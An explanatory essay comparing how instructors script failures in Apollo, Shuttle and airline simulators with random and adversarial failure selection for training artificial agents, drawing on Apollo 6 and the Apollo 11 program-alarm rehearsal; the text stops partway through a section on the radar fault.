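# Scripted failure injection in spaceflight and airline simulators, compared with random and adversarial training of artificial agents

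## What it means to insert failures into a simulator

Failure injection means deliberately making a simulated system malfunction, or appear to malfunction, during a training or test run. Instructors in spaceflight and airline simulators have done this since the 1960s so that crews can practise for rare emergencies before they meet them in flight. A typical case is an engine that stops just after take-off. Few airline pilots will ever see this outside a simulator, and those who do have seconds to respond. Engineers who train artificial agents (computer programs that learn to control a vehicle or a robot) face the same shortage of rare events. They have two other ways to supply them, which are varying the simulator at random and training a second program to pick situations that the agent handles badly.

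Woodling, Faber and colleagues (1973) explain in *Apollo Experience Report* why space crews depend on simulators even more than test pilots do. A test pilot can learn by pushing an aircraft a little further on each flight, but a space crew commits to the entire mission at lift-off and must already be proficient by then. The crews of Apollo 11 to 15 spent slightly more than half of their training time in simulators.

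### The machine and the people who run it

A simulator connects a replica of the crew's cabin to computers and visual displays. At each small time step, the computers read the positions of the controls, solve equations for the resulting forces, fuel flows, voltages and temperatures, and update the state of the vehicle. They then drive the instruments, the view through the windows, the sounds and, in some simulators, the motion of the cabin.

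*Introduction to Shuttle Mission Simulation* (Tsiao and Marena, 1983) describes the simulator in which NASA trained Space Shuttle crews. It used about 56 mathematical models of things such as the fuel cells, hydraulics, wind and main engines. It also contained real flight computers running the real flight software, partly because the simulator's main computer was too slow to imitate them.

In an airline simulator, the instructor usually sits inside the cabin. Air France's *B787 Flight Simulator Instructor Manual* describes a seat behind the flight deck, with touch screens from which the instructor sets the weather, adds other aircraft, answers the crew's text messages as air traffic control would, and inserts faults. The Shuttle simulator needed a team of four instructors (specialists in control, navigation and systems, plus a team lead), who watched the astronauts from a separate room. When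 NASA linked the simulator to Mission Control, eight more instructors in a room beside the control room watched the flight controllers, who were also trainees. A simulation supervisor headed this group, which planned the sessions, wrote scripts listing the malfunctions for each run, and debriefed the controllers and the crew.

### How a failure gets in

Every inserted failure needs a trigger. The simplest is manual selection by the instructor. On the Air France screens, a fault selected in "direct" mode takes effect at once. The instructor can also arm a fault to take effect when a condition is met. The available conditions include a height, a heading, a time, a movement of the landing-gear lever, and the aircraft's speed crossing V1 (beyond which the crew can no longer count on stopping on the runway) or V2 (the speed the aircraft needs to climb away safely with one engine failed). The instructor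 can combine several conditions with "and" and "or".

*TM 55-6930-214-10*, a US Army manual for a helicopter simulator, reserves automatic triggers for skilled pilots and prescribes that instructors insert failures by hand for beginners. In its example of an automatic trigger, engine No. 1 fails when the helicopter is above 30 feet, slower than 10 knots and 30 minutes into the mission. The manual explains that these conditions may be met when the trainee already has too much to do, so the instructor gets a warning ten seconds before the failure and can cancel it.

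Once the trigger fires, the software changes something in the model. Some faults are simply on or off, such as landing gear that fails, while others take a value, such as the rate of a fuel leak. The model's equations then determine the effects. In the Shuttle simulator, a malfunction in one subsystem could spread mathematically to others, so the instructor did not have to fake each consequence by hand. When an engine on a twin-engined airliner stops after take-off, it loses thrust, the other engine's thrust swings the nose towards the failed engine, the climb weakens, and the generator driven by the failed engine goes offline. The crew gets only indications such as the swing of the nose, falling gauges and warning messages, and has to work out the cause from them.

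An instructor can insert a cause, such as a sticking valve, or only a symptom, such as a warning light that comes on while the valve works normally, and the difference matters a good deal. The guidance on instrument failures for Prepar3D, a desktop flight simulator, illustrates this. In a real aircraft, an instructor can practise the loss of an instrument only by covering it, which makes the loss complete, instantaneous and obvious. In a simulator, the instrument can fail as real ones often do, without anybody noticing at first, and the pilot then has to spot that it disagrees with the other instruments.

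Symptoms alone are still worth inserting, because sensors and data links fail too. Harold Miller worked on simulations for Project Mercury, NASA's first crewed programme. In *The Early Days of Simulation and Operations* (2013), he recalls that his group could fail "a valve or signal", and that flight controllers who saw anything odd first had to ask, "Is it real or bad data?" But a symptom alone is not enough when the instructor wants to rehearse its cause. If the engine-failure warning lights up after take-off while the engine keeps pushing, a pilot who cross-checks will find normal thrust and no swing of the nose, and will correctly leave the engine running, which is the response to a false alarm. A pilot who shuts the engine down because the light came on will have rehearsed a mistake.

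A simulator can produce only the failures that somebody has built into it, whether they are chosen by a script, at random or by an adversary. Tsiao and Marena put the Shuttle simulator's catalogue at roughly 6,800 malfunctions. They add that the simulator left out effects for which engineers had no hard data, and that its responses might be inaccurate in extreme conditions outside normal tolerances. Rare failures are quite likely to involve those effects or conditions. The Army instructor could insert or remove a fault but could not change how it behaved.

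### Whether the simulation responds to the trainee

In an open-loop simulation the course of events is fixed beforehand. In a closed-loop simulation it depends on what the trainees do. Miller's Mercury exercises were open-loop as far as the flight path went: his group had taped the trajectories in advance and had to guess when a controller would call for an abort. If the call came early, the displays showed the booster flying on regardless. (NASA closed the loop for the Gemini and Apollo programmes that followed.)

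An open-loop simulation of an engine failure after take-off can teach a pilot to notice and name the failure, but it teaches little about flying the aircraft afterwards. The pilot has to make a series of corrections, each of which changes the next problem. Too little rudder lets the aircraft drift off its heading, too steep a climb loses the speed it needs, and shutting down the wrong engine leaves it with no thrust. Only a closed-loop simulation can present these further problems, because they result from the pilot's own actions.

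A closed-loop simulation can end in a crash, so simulators can be stopped and reset. On the Air France simulator, a touchdown at more than 1,200 feet per minute counts as a crash and freezes the simulation. The instructor can then put the aircraft back on the runway. The simulator can also store up to ten snapshots, which let a crew return to an earlier moment in the flight and try again. The Army instructor could restart with new conditions or, according to *TM 55-6930-214-10*, override the crash and continue the flight. A complete reset of the Shuttle simulator took about two minutes.

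The same injected failure can serve for training or for testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses separate terms for the two. Its *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015) describes line-oriented flight training (LOFT) as a realistic simulated trip in which a full crew practices normal and emergency procedures and teamwork. A line operational evaluation looks much the same from the cockpit but is designed to test the crew's skills. SKYbrary's *Line-Oriented Flight Training*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, quotes British guidance that LOFT should not be used to check individuals and that a crew needing more practice afterwards should get it without stigma. The choice of failure also depends on the purpose. A test should reveal what trainees cannot do, while training should make them better able to do it, so a failure that defeats everyone may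 expose a weakness but teach little.

### Trainees that are programs

An artificial agent can use the simulator without the cabin. At each time step it receives an observation, a list of numbers such as airspeed, height, bank angle and thrust, and returns an action, another list of numbers that sets the controls. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers.

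The designers attach a score, the reward, to each step. They might award a small positive number for every second of steady climb and a large negative one for hitting the ground. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, after which the software resets the simulator and begins the next. If an episode lasts T steps and yields rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, its total is

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

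and training means adjusting the policy so that the average of R over many episodes goes up. At the start the agent's actions are close to random and nearly every flight ends in a crash. The training procedure makes the actions that led to better totals more likely and the others less likely, and repeats this over a very large number of episodes. To test the agent, the engineers stop adjusting the policy and simply count how it does.

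An airline crew that loses control after an engine failure discusses it with the instructor and may need only another attempt or two. The agent gets R but no explanation, so it needs far more attempts. However, computers can often run many of its episodes at once and faster than real time.

### Three ways to choose the engine failure

Simulator time limits how many failures human crews can practice. Tsiao and Marena's table of required hours gives a Shuttle pilot 332 hours in the mission simulator and another 64 in simulations joined to Mission Control. Divided evenly among the catalogue's 6,800 malfunctions, those hours allow less than four minutes for each. The catalogue also yields about 23 million possible pairs of malfunctions. Many are pointless, but there are too many to sort through by trying them on astronauts, so someone has to choose which failures to simulate.

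**People can write the failure into a script.** An instructor preparing an engine failure after take-off might decide that the right engine stops as the aircraft climbs through 100 feet, when the aircraft is heavy and the cloud is too low for a quick visual return. The FAA calls such a segment an event set. It contains the event that starts the trouble, further events that support it, and possibly distractions, such as a radio call at the wrong moment. The instructor has a reason for each detail and can explain it in the debriefing, but the script can contain only what its author thought of.

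Before each episode, a program can randomly pick which engine fails, the height at which it fails, the share of thrust it loses, the aircraft's weight and the wind, all from ranges that the designers have set. Some combinations will be ones that no instructor would have written down, but most will be unremarkable. If the program draws the height evenly between the ground and 3,000 feet, only one failure in thirty will happen in the first 100 feet, where it is most dangerous. An agent that trains on a million failures will still meet about 33,000 of these. A crew with time for forty would meet one or two, which partly explains why airlines don't choose failures at random.

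**A program can learn to pick the failure.** This second program, the learned adversary, chooses the failure and the conditions in which it occurs, and its reward rises when the flying agent does badly. At first it chooses blindly. If engine failures at 80 feet on a heavy aircraft produce more crashes than failures at 2,000 feet, it comes to pick them more often, and the agent gets more practice with them. As the agent improves, those failures bring the adversary less reward, and it shifts to others, perhaps a partial loss of thrust that is harder to recognise. If nothing limits the adversary, it may settle on stopping both engines at 50 feet, which would teach any pilot very little. The designers therefore have to restrict its choices or score them in a subtler way.

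These methods overlap. The scripted session in the Air France simulator can include gusts that the software varies pseudo-randomly, and people set the ranges used in random training. But to anticipate failures, scripted training relies on the instructor's knowledge of what goes wrong, random training on a large number of trials, and adversarial training on a search guided by the trainee's weaknesses.

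Methods of choosing which failures to insert should ultimately be judged by how they affect a trainee who later meets a rare failure in reality. That effect depends on which method finds the failures that matter, rather than those that are merely frequent, vivid or impossible to survive, and on whether rehearsal helps at all with a real failure that nobody rehearsed. Both points are disputed.

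## The Apollo supervisors' case for failures written by experts

In September 1959, before it had put anyone into space, NASA formed a small group to train Project Mercury's flight controllers to handle failures. These engineers would watch the spacecraft's data and advise the flight director, who was in charge of the control room. Miller joined the group at the start and later headed the branch that ran the Gemini and Apollo simulations. He and his colleagues came to believe that a failure is worth rehearsing if it forces people to make a difficult decision, even if it is unlikely to happen. Choosing such failures takes someone who knows the mission, its rules and the people who will fly it.

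### From taped flights to a closed loop

For each Mercury flight, Miller's group usually had five to seven taped launches, some normal and some not. It planned these trajectories weeks ahead, so on the day it could change little except some of the readings from the spacecraft's systems. Before the MA-7 flight of May 1962, the paperwork for a case might be a single sheet of scribbled notes.

During this period, the group made a lasting decision to have the capsule trainer produce the same stream of data as a real capsule, instead of feeding its readings straight to the controllers' consoles. The signals then had to pass through the control centre's own equipment, so the technicians who maintained it got practice at tracing bad readings. The rehearsals also exposed faults in the equipment before a flight depended on it.

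In 1962 Miller's section designed the simulation system for the new control centre in Houston. Miller decided to make it closed-loop, which meant replacing tapes with working models of the vehicles. Chris Kraft, the head of flight operations, questioned him alone about the design for more than three hours before telling him to go ahead. Mel Brooks, a colleague, wanted to use real hardware for the Agena, the uncrewed target with which Gemini crews would dock. Miller objected that technicians would have to modify the classified hardware for every flight, with flights only two months apart, and that people might learn the wrong things from an out-of-date copy. Brooks lost the argument after several months, and IBM wrote a digital model.

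The group had never run more than four launch aborts in a day at Cape Canaveral, but it ran nine on the first day of simulations in Houston. Not all training became closed-loop at once, however. The Gemini trainers could not calculate a launch in real time, so launch cases stayed partly preplanned, and controllers rehearsing at distant tracking stations worked open-loop until the end of Gemini.

Closed-loop simulations were also harder to get right. When the group first rehearsed a Gemini rendezvous, the two simulated spacecraft met after 24 orbits instead of three, and this happened on three consecutive days. Kraft told Miller not to call him back until it worked, and said he would postpone the mission if he could not practise the rendezvous. An engineer eventually found that one sign in the launch direction was reversed.

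### From the planning meeting to the debriefing

In *Oral History 2 Transcript*, Gene Kranz (1999) describes how a simulation supervisor began his work by sitting in while Kranz, other flight directors and astronauts planned the lunar landing. The supervisor wrote down where they could not agree, where they had settled something only because it was late and they were frustrated, and where they got on badly.

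Much of this planning concerned the mission rules, which set out what to do when a given failure appears. In another interview that year, Kranz (1999) puts the Apollo rulebook at about four inches thick, with thousands of rules. Controllers agreed on the rules and wrote them down before a flight because there is often no time to argue during one. But a rule that seems sensible in a meeting can be wrong, or people may not follow it under pressure. A supervisor who disagreed with a rule could therefore write a case to test whether the team would stick to it. He could also look for situations that the rules did not cover, which is how the guidance computer's program alarms came to be included in the last rehearsals for Apollo 11.

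Some rules deliberately left a decision open. NASA's managers feared that a crash on the Moon might leave them with too little data to explain it, so they wanted a numerical minimum of data for continuing the landing. Kranz held out for a rule that let the flight director decide whether there was enough data. The only way to check such a rule is to watch a flight director apply it while the data comes and goes.

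Sim coordinators turned the supervisor's ideas into documented cases. They also drew up the schedule and requested any simulator changes needed for unusual failures, about nine months ahead for major changes. A case could last seconds or hours. The supervisors split long missions into segments and wrote cases for each, and rarely ran a long mission from end to end.

During a run, the supervisor and his team watched the controllers through a window and could insert failures in the spacecraft, the boosters or the ground equipment. The technicians who normally supported the controllers sometimes helped the supervisor's team, for instance by making a console fail. Supervisors could also take a controller out of the exercise. In the Mercury simulations, one might tell a controller that he was having a heart attack, and the flight director then had to manage without him.

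The supervisors regularly gave one case to new flight dynamics officers, the controllers responsible for the trajectory. They adjusted the simulated booster's thrust so that the spacecraft ended up in an orbit with a low point so low that it would soon fall back into the atmosphere. The crew had to coast for half an orbit before firing the engine, because a burn mainly changes an orbit's height on the opposite side of the Earth, and a burn near the low point would raise the high point instead. The natural reaction is to fire at once, and Ed Pavelka, the first officer to get this case, had the crew do so. The case required only a change in thrust, but its author had to know both orbital mechanics and what a newcomer in a hurry is likely to do.

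In the debriefing after the run, the supervisor told the team what he thought it had got wrong. Kranz calls some of these sessions "absolutely brutal". He says that during training a flight director had to accept whatever criticism the supervisor gave.

### The power-down checklists

Before Apollo 9, the first crewed flight of the lunar module, Kranz's team handled a rehearsal badly. In the debriefing, which turned out to matter a year later, the supervisor, Jerry Griffith, asked, "Why did you leave the lunar module powered up?" He thought the controllers should have a checklist for switching equipment off, because in any trouble they might need the power later. They agreed and began writing a series of emergency power-down checklists.

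In April 1970 an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13. The command module lost its normal power supply, and the crew had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat on the way home. Kranz describes the checklists as the first line of defence.

He does not say which failure started the trouble in the Apollo 9 rehearsal, but it hardly matters, because Griffith had noticed an omission by the controllers that would have hurt them in many different emergencies. Finding it took someone who watched the team work and then asked about it, since it would not have appeared on a list of parts that might break.

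The checklists covered only part of what Apollo 13 needed. Miller says that his group had run a more limited simulation of a similar emergency, in which the controllers worked out some of the procedures. But Mission Control had to rework many instructions during the flight. According to NASA's *Plan Train Fly* (2013), controllers had to read all of these to the crew by radio, including the steps for adapting an air-purifying canister with tape and covers from the flight plan.

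### The rules for choosing failures

Miller's group worked by a short list of rules, one of which was "All failures were possible!" The group rarely if ever asked how probable a failure was. It wanted to exercise procedures, mission rules and communication between people, and an improbable failure can do that as well as a probable one.

The flights lend this some support. George Low writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that NASA shook and heated components that were otherwise ready for installation, and that engineers had to explain every failure. Even so, he counts 38 anomalies on the two spacecraft of Apollo 10, which met all its objectives. Backup equipment did not rule out surprises either. Apollo's designers provided three fuel cells, although one alone could bring the spacecraft back from the Moon. Kranz and Covington report in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program* that lightning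 struck Apollo 12 at 36.5 seconds after lift-off and disconnected all three. Anyone who estimated that risk by multiplying three small probabilities would have thought it practically impossible.

The supervisors did not insert catastrophic failures, because every problem had to have a solution. Controllers who face an unsolvable problem have nothing to work out and little to discuss afterwards. The Mercury simulations left out serious medical problems in orbit for this reason. The rule guaranteed only that a solution existed, not that the team would find it, and Kranz's controllers crashed repeatedly in their landing rehearsals. Some researchers who train artificial agents use a formal counterpart called regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's own. The rule's drawback is that somebody has to judge beforehand whether a failure has a solution, and may wrongly discard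 one that a resourceful team would have survived.

The supervisors gave no grades. They meant the simulations to make a team out of the controllers and the crew, and the flight director decided whether that team was ready. But NASA also used the simulations to weed out people who could not work in real time, and flight directors occasionally asked the supervisors for their opinion. Controllers told Miller that a real mission was less stressful. In a simulation they knew that someone was going to have a problem, that Kraft and the flight directors would be watching, and that they could lose their place at the console over a bad mistake. Debriefings were perhaps franker because the person who inserted the failures did not decide anybody's career, though the controllers must still have been aware of the people who did.

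Controllers took classes on how the spacecraft worked, taught by Gordon Ferguson's section and by instructors the manufacturers supplied. Simulations were not meant to teach this. A full simulation tied up the control room, the simulator and often the crew, so using one to explain the systems would have been wasteful. Controllers who already knew the systems could spend the session deciding what to do about a failure.

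### The dispute with Marshall

A closed-loop launch required a model of the Saturn rocket, and the data was at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the Saturn. Miller became co-chairman of a joint panel to arrange the transfer. Marshall's engineers were reluctant to hand over the data, and they disliked the idea of rehearsing failures they thought improbable. They wanted Houston to take its failures from a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a design part by part, list the ways each part can fail, and work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system.

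This position was reasonable, because a supervisor who relies on his own judgement may overlook a whole subsystem, while the analysis takes every part in turn and gives each failure a physical cause. Simulator time was also scarce. Kranz estimates that his team had only about 40 hours of training for the first lunar landing, and practising failures that could not happen would have been a poor use of that time.

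Miller found Marshall's proposal very restrictive. If the analysis showed that a failure was likely, engineers would fix the part, and the failure would then no longer be realistic. Miller also did not want Marshall to control which faults his group introduced. The argument went on for about a year, until an IBM employee annoyed some of the Marshall people and the meetings stopped. By then Houston had enough data to build its model.

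The case that caused the most trouble was the loss of two of the five engines on the S-II, the second stage of the Saturn V. Marshall's booster group said it could never happen. Houston simulated it because the resulting trajectory made the controllers work through their procedures and rules. Miller writes that the S-II lost two engines on the next mission, and that Marshall never again complained to him about an unrealistic simulation.

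That mission was Apollo 6, an uncrewed test flight on 4 April 1968, and the flight data supports the main part of the story. Engine No. 2 lost some of its thrust 319 seconds into the flight and shut down at 413 seconds. Engine No. 3 stopped just over a second later. Samuel Phillips, in *The Shakedown Cruises*, traces the failure of engine No. 2 to a fuel-line bellows that flexed too much in flight, cracked and leaked. Engine No. 3 was healthy, but someone had swapped the control wires for the two engines' liquid oxygen valves. When engine No. 2 failed, the command to close its valve went to engine No. 3 instead. Miller's memory of a backup cutoff signal that went to a good engine is correct in substance.

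It is harder to confirm that the rehearsal came first. Miller was writing 45 years later and gives no date for the rehearsal, so the only evidence for the order is his memory. People do misremember this flight. Kranz's 1999 account, for example, mistakenly puts the lost engines in the first stage.

If Miller has the order right, the swapped wires show why Marshall's engineers could be so confident and so wrong. Suppose that each of the five engines has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and that one failure has no influence on another. Five engines form ten pairs, so the chance of losing at least two is about

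10 × (1/100)² = 1 in 1,000.

With the wires of engines No. 2 and No. 3 interchanged, the failure of either one also stops the other. The chance of losing two engines is then about 2 in 100, or twenty times as high. (The 1 in 100 is invented, but any small number gives a similar result.) The lower figure may be right, but only for a rocket wired as the drawings show. The guidance computer's programmers had made the same assumption. They had allowed for the loss of one engine, and the program took no action when the second one stopped.

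Houston's supervisors had not foreseen the swapped wires either. They did not need to, because they had picked the failure for its effect. A rocket can lose two engines for many reasons, most of which nobody will foresee, but the controllers face much the same decisions each time. They have to judge whether the rocket is still under control, whether it can still reach a usable orbit, and when to abort if it can't. This is probably the best argument for letting people who know the operation choose the failures. They can prepare a team for causes they have not imagined, as long as they have imagined the resulting situation.

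However, the rehearsal did not reveal the weak bellows or the wiring error. Low writes that the failures on Apollo 6 led to extensive ground tests and hardware changes before the rocket flew again. Marshall's kind of analysis is meant to find bad parts so that they can be replaced, and a crew would much rather have a reliable engine than rehearse for its failure.

It is also unclear how much the rehearsal helped during the actual flight. According to Kranz, the controllers should have called an abort, but they watched the rocket continue because its remaining engines were still running. Those engines got it into orbit, although an elliptical one.

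### "Unrealistic" failures

Like Marshall, the astronauts constantly told Miller's group that its failures were unrealistic. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, would berate the group one day and thank it the next. Cliff Charlesworth, a flight director, sometimes told Miller after a run that it was the most unrealistic simulation he had ever seen. When the group simulated the loss of the entire control centre at Cape Canaveral, the controllers dismissed the idea. Then, several weeks before a crewed flight, a bulldozer cut through the power cables and put the control centre out of action for hours. The controllers quickly developed backup procedures.

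Miller replies, in part, that the problem Charlesworth had objected to would invariably turn up in the mission. He concedes that his group was extremely fortunate in its choice of cases, and he describes only the ones that later occurred.

A better reply is that an improbable failure can still unfold exactly as it would in flight. In that sense, it can meet Kranz's requirement that the supervisor's scenarios be "utterly realistic", even under the rule that all failures are possible. In one of Miller's scenarios, an Agena pressure tank leaked. His group calculated how large the hole should be so that the controllers had to act before the pressure fell below a critical value. Charlesworth criticised him for it, but on the next mission an Agena tank did leak, and the real pressure curve was almost identical to the simulated one. Although the supervisors had invented the hole, they had properly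 worked out the consequences that the controllers had to recognise and respond to.

Accurate data did not ensure that people would behave as they had in the rehearsal. Miller's group simulated a loose heat shield for the flight of John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, although Glenn himself did not take part. During the flight, a signal suggested that the shield was loose, and the controllers reacted quite differently than they had in the simulation. Kraft asked the manufacturer's representative whether the instrument had failed and what to do, but got no recommendation for two orbits. He eventually followed his own team's advice and left the retrorocket package attached in case the shield was loose. Miller remarks that the real event demanded more self-reliance than most of the simulated ones.

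### The Shuttle and the loss of experienced people

The Space Shuttle's instructors kept much of the Apollo arrangement, but many of the people were new. Kranz (2011), in *Edited Oral History Transcript*, estimates that he lost about 40 percent of his very qualified staff in the transition to the Shuttle and had to bring in graduates straight from college. Other veterans left NASA as the first Shuttle flights approached. Any method that relies on expert knowledge is vulnerable to such losses, since a supervisor who has never seen a real mission go wrong will probably write poorer cases.

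NASA made each new generation of controllers learn the vehicle in a fixed order. They obtained the raw engineering drawings from the manufacturer and combined them into schematics showing how the electrical, structural and other systems depended on one another. From these they compiled handbooks, then wrote the normal and emergency procedures. They wrote the mission rules only after that, such as the one requiring a Shuttle to return early if its payload bay doors would not open in orbit. By then, Kranz says, they knew intimately what kinds of things could go wrong. Almost ten years later, they could program the rules on workstations.

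The supervisors' own knowledge may have been preserved less well. Miller argues that a detailed analysis of a flight is incomplete without a history of the simulations that preceded it. His group documented its cases much better after MA-7, but he does not know whether anyone saved the documents.

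## The program-alarm rehearsal before Apollo 11

In a simulation in the summer of 1969, a lunar module was descending to the Moon when its guidance computer showed a program alarm, a numbered warning that the software had met an abnormal condition. The flight controllers did not recognise the alarm and aborted the landing unnecessarily. On 20 July, the computer in the real lunar module showed five alarms of the same general kind, and the controllers let the landing continue. If nobody kept the supervisors' case documents, the paperwork for the simulated run is probably the most regrettable loss.

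The episode is now a standard example of a rehearsal that later proved useful. Much of the testimony comes from interviews that the participants gave 30 to 50 years later, and they disagree about who ran the rehearsal, when it happened and whose idea it was.

### The run and the debriefing

Training for the landing began late because the simulators did not yet have the landing software. Kranz (1999) recalls that the first month went so well that his team became cocky. The supervisor then made the descents harder. Near the surface, a lunar module that is falling fast enough will hit the ground even at full throttle, because the engine needs time to stop the fall. The height at which a crash becomes unavoidable depends on the speed, and the controllers had data about three seconds old. For a couple of weeks they either waited too long and crashed or aborted landings they could have completed.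 Ahr, an IBM engineer, told Fortune (2019) that a mistaken abort felt as if the air had gone out of the building. Kraft, who was listening from his office, phoned to offer help, and Kranz put in a switch to stop his telephone from ringing.

Supervisors normally used the last runs before a flight to build confidence, but Dick Koos, whom NASA had hired from the Army's missile programme for his computer experience, did not. By the middle of the final day, Kranz was seething because he wanted to practise the timing of the landing and his team kept having to abort. Then, halfway through another descent, program alarms appeared that the controllers had never seen or studied.

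Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, had to advise on the alarms. His job was to check that the lunar module's computer was working and had the spacecraft's position right. Jack Garman, a software engineer in his mid-twenties, supported him from a back room. According to Monash Lens' *Koos control*, the two men found in the manual that the computer was overloaded and could not run all its programs. They concluded that an abort was the only safe response to an unfamiliar error in the computer controlling the landing. An article reposted in *Apollo 11*, a thread on an airline pilots' forum, puts the abort at 10,000 feet and quotes Bales's reason: "Something was going on we didn't understand, so I thought we should abort."

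This was a defensible reason, because a computer fault that nobody understands may get worse, and an abort becomes riskier as the spacecraft gets lower. But Bales had treated his own ignorance of the alarm as evidence that the spacecraft was in trouble.

In the interview *Steve Bales* (Burland, 2019), Bales describes how the debriefings went. The flight director spoke first, then each controller, then the crew, and finally the simulation team. Kranz's team thought it had done everything right, but Koos told the controllers that they should have checked whether the guidance and navigation were still working and the jets still firing. If they were, the team should have ignored the alarms and considered an abort only if something else was also wrong. The controllers told him he was "full of baloney".

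### Where the accounts disagree

Garman gave two different timings for the rehearsal. In his 2001 NASA oral history, quoted in collectSPACE's *Jack Garman, NASA engineer who 'saved' Apollo 11 from alarms, dies* (2016), he placed it "a few months" before the flight. But he wrote "a few weeks" in *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*, his notes for a talk in 2005. The table lists both with the other main accounts.

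| Account | When | Alarm | Who inserted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kranz | about two weeks before launch | a series of program alarms | Koos |
| Bales, in Burland | a couple of weeks before the landing | similar to the real ones | "sneaky" simulation staff, unless the simulator itself went wrong |
| Garman, in collectSPACE | a few months before the flight | one that made the computer restart | the trainers, with Garman's help |
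| Miller | no date | a computer overload light | Jay Honeycutt |
| Monash Lens | 5 July 1969 | 1201 | Koos, as "Case Number 26" |

The rehearsal took place around 5 July. That date fits both Kranz's and Bales's memories, and the article in the *Apollo 11* thread puts the run 11 days before the 16 July launch. Garman's "few months" disagrees with these accounts, but he later corrected it. The exact day is less certain because Kranz says that neither he nor anyone else is sure whether the run was the last exercise or the one before.

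Koos and Honeycutt may both deserve credit for the simulation. Miller remembers that several supervisors shared the landing mission, with Koos in the lead, and that Honeycutt handled the landing and ran this particular simulation. Koos could therefore have led the debriefing on a case that Honeycutt had run. Miller headed the branch until about the time of the landing, and he thanks Koos for helping with his memories, so his account deserves some weight. Still, he introduces it with "As I remember", and Kranz, who was being tested in the simulation, is definite about Koos's role.

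Garman said he clearly recalled helping the trainers devise a couple of "semi-fatal" computer errors, and that the alarm was one of these or a variation on one. Hack the Moon's *Jack Garman* says that he asked for the simulation testing. If Garman did supply the error, he presumably knew roughly what it would do, which makes it odd that, as Monash Lens reports, he joined Bales in treating it as unknown. In the oral history, Garman attributes the abort to Bales and does not explain what advice he himself gave. His recollection makes it unlikely that the simulator merely malfunctioned, a possibility Bales left open.

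Accounts differ most on the alarm's number. Monash Lens gives 1201, IFLScience gives 1202, and The Sunday Post, which interviewed Bales, gives 1210. The 1210 may be 1201 with two digits swapped, but this cannot be confirmed without the case documents.

The crew's identity is also uncertain. According to Monash Lens, Dave Scott and Jim Irwin of the Apollo 12 backup crew were in the simulator. Kranz does not name the crew for the aborted run, but he says that Armstrong and Aldrin had left by the next day, which might mean that they flew it. However, NASA's *Apollo Era Hero John “Jack” Garman Dies* describes the 1202 alarm as one that Armstrong and Aldrin had never seen in training, which favours Scott and Irwin.

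Kranz, Bales and Garman agree on the main events. All three remember that Bales called an abort over a computer alarm and that a study of the alarms followed.

### How the computer coped with too much work

Koos objected to the abort because of what the alarm indicated about the computer. The lunar module's computer had one processor and could do only one thing at a time. Don Eyles, who programmed part of the landing software at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, explains that the programmers made it seem to do several by dividing most of the work into jobs and giving each a priority. A supervising program, the Executive, always ran the waiting job with the highest priority. If a more urgent job came up, the Executive suspended the current one and returned to it later.

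The computer had eight small blocks of memory, called core sets, to store the unfinished results of suspended jobs. Each core set had 12 registers. A job that used vectors and matrices also needed one of five larger blocks of 43 registers, called VAC areas (short for "vector accumulator"). Each job kept its blocks until it finished, so the computer could have at most eight jobs in progress, and at most five that used vectors.

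The biggest job during the landing was SERVICER. Every two seconds, a short routine read the accelerometers and scheduled a new SERVICER job, which updated the spacecraft's position and velocity, calculated how to steer, sent throttle and attitude commands, and refreshed the displays. Because SERVICER took so long, the programmers gave it a low priority so that shorter jobs could interrupt it.

If something used so much of the computer's time that SERVICER could not finish within its two seconds, the clock would still schedule another SERVICER. The new copy would take a core set and a VAC area while the unfinished copy was still using one of each. If this kept happening, the computer would run out of core sets or VAC areas. Alarm 1202 meant that a job needed a core set and none was free, and alarm 1201 meant the same for a VAC area.

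The Executive then forced a restart, which worked as follows:

1. It cleared out all the jobs in progress, including the unfinished copies of SERVICER.
2. It consulted tables in which the programs had recorded how far each essential job had got.
3. It resumed those jobs from the last recorded point, and kept only the newest copy of SERVICER.
4. It left out everything else, such as an extra display that an astronaut had asked for. He could ask for it again.

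The programmers had to place the recorded restart points so that repeating the work since the last one would not cause errors. For example, if a program adds one to a number and then repeats that step after a restart, the number ends up one too high.

They had added this protection at NASA's request about a year before the flight, mainly in case the power flickered. They also tested it with a crude form of random failure injection. A simulator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a button that restarted the computer, and Eyles and his colleagues sometimes pressed it at random moments to try to expose another bug. Eyles writes that once the protection worked, the simulated flight always continued.

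So Koos had good grounds for saying that an overload alarm need not end a landing, but a restart could not clear every overload. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA about the real alarms, distinguishes a temporary overload, which a restart can clear, from a permanent one, which it calls "very dangerous". SERVICER did its navigation first and its steering commands last. If it kept running out of time, the computer might still track the spacecraft's position correctly while sending the autopilot outdated commands. It therefore made sense to check the guidance and the jets as well as the navigation, rather than just memorise that a certain alarm number was harmless.

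### From Kranz's order to Garman's list

After the debriefing, Kranz told Bales to produce rules for every program alarm, even if he had to work on it every day until the launch. In Kranz's account, Bales called late that night to say, "Koos was right." The next day the team ran more landings with the Apollo 12 crew and tried combinations of alarms. Miller remembers that Kranz and a group of controllers spent several days on the alarms. The two accounts are compatible if Bales settled the disputed alarm quickly and the other alarms took longer.

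Bales and Garman consulted the people who had written the software and built the hardware. These experts said the alarms could not occur during a landing, because the programmers had put them in to check the software. Marshall's engineers had been just as sure that the S-II would never lose two engines. Garman kept pressing, and the experts eventually agreed to say which alarms would be safe "in the unlikely event" that they appeared, which would be unsafe, and which would call for a judgement.

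Alarms 1201 and 1202 went into the last group. Eyles summarises the decision on 1202 as a "go" unless the alarm came too often or the spacecraft strayed from its path. Garman wrote the list in pencil on grid paper, since nobody had a word processor and tables were hard to type, and put it under the plexiglas on his console. Bales kept another copy under the glass on his own console, according to Howell (2019) in *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call*.

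### The radar fault

The real alarms began with the rendezvous radar, which had no part in the landing but which the crew would need later to find the command module in lunar orbit. Eyles thinks the checklist had it switched on during the descent simply so that it would be warm if they had to abort. Its mode switch was set so that the crew controlled the radar instead of the computer doing so.

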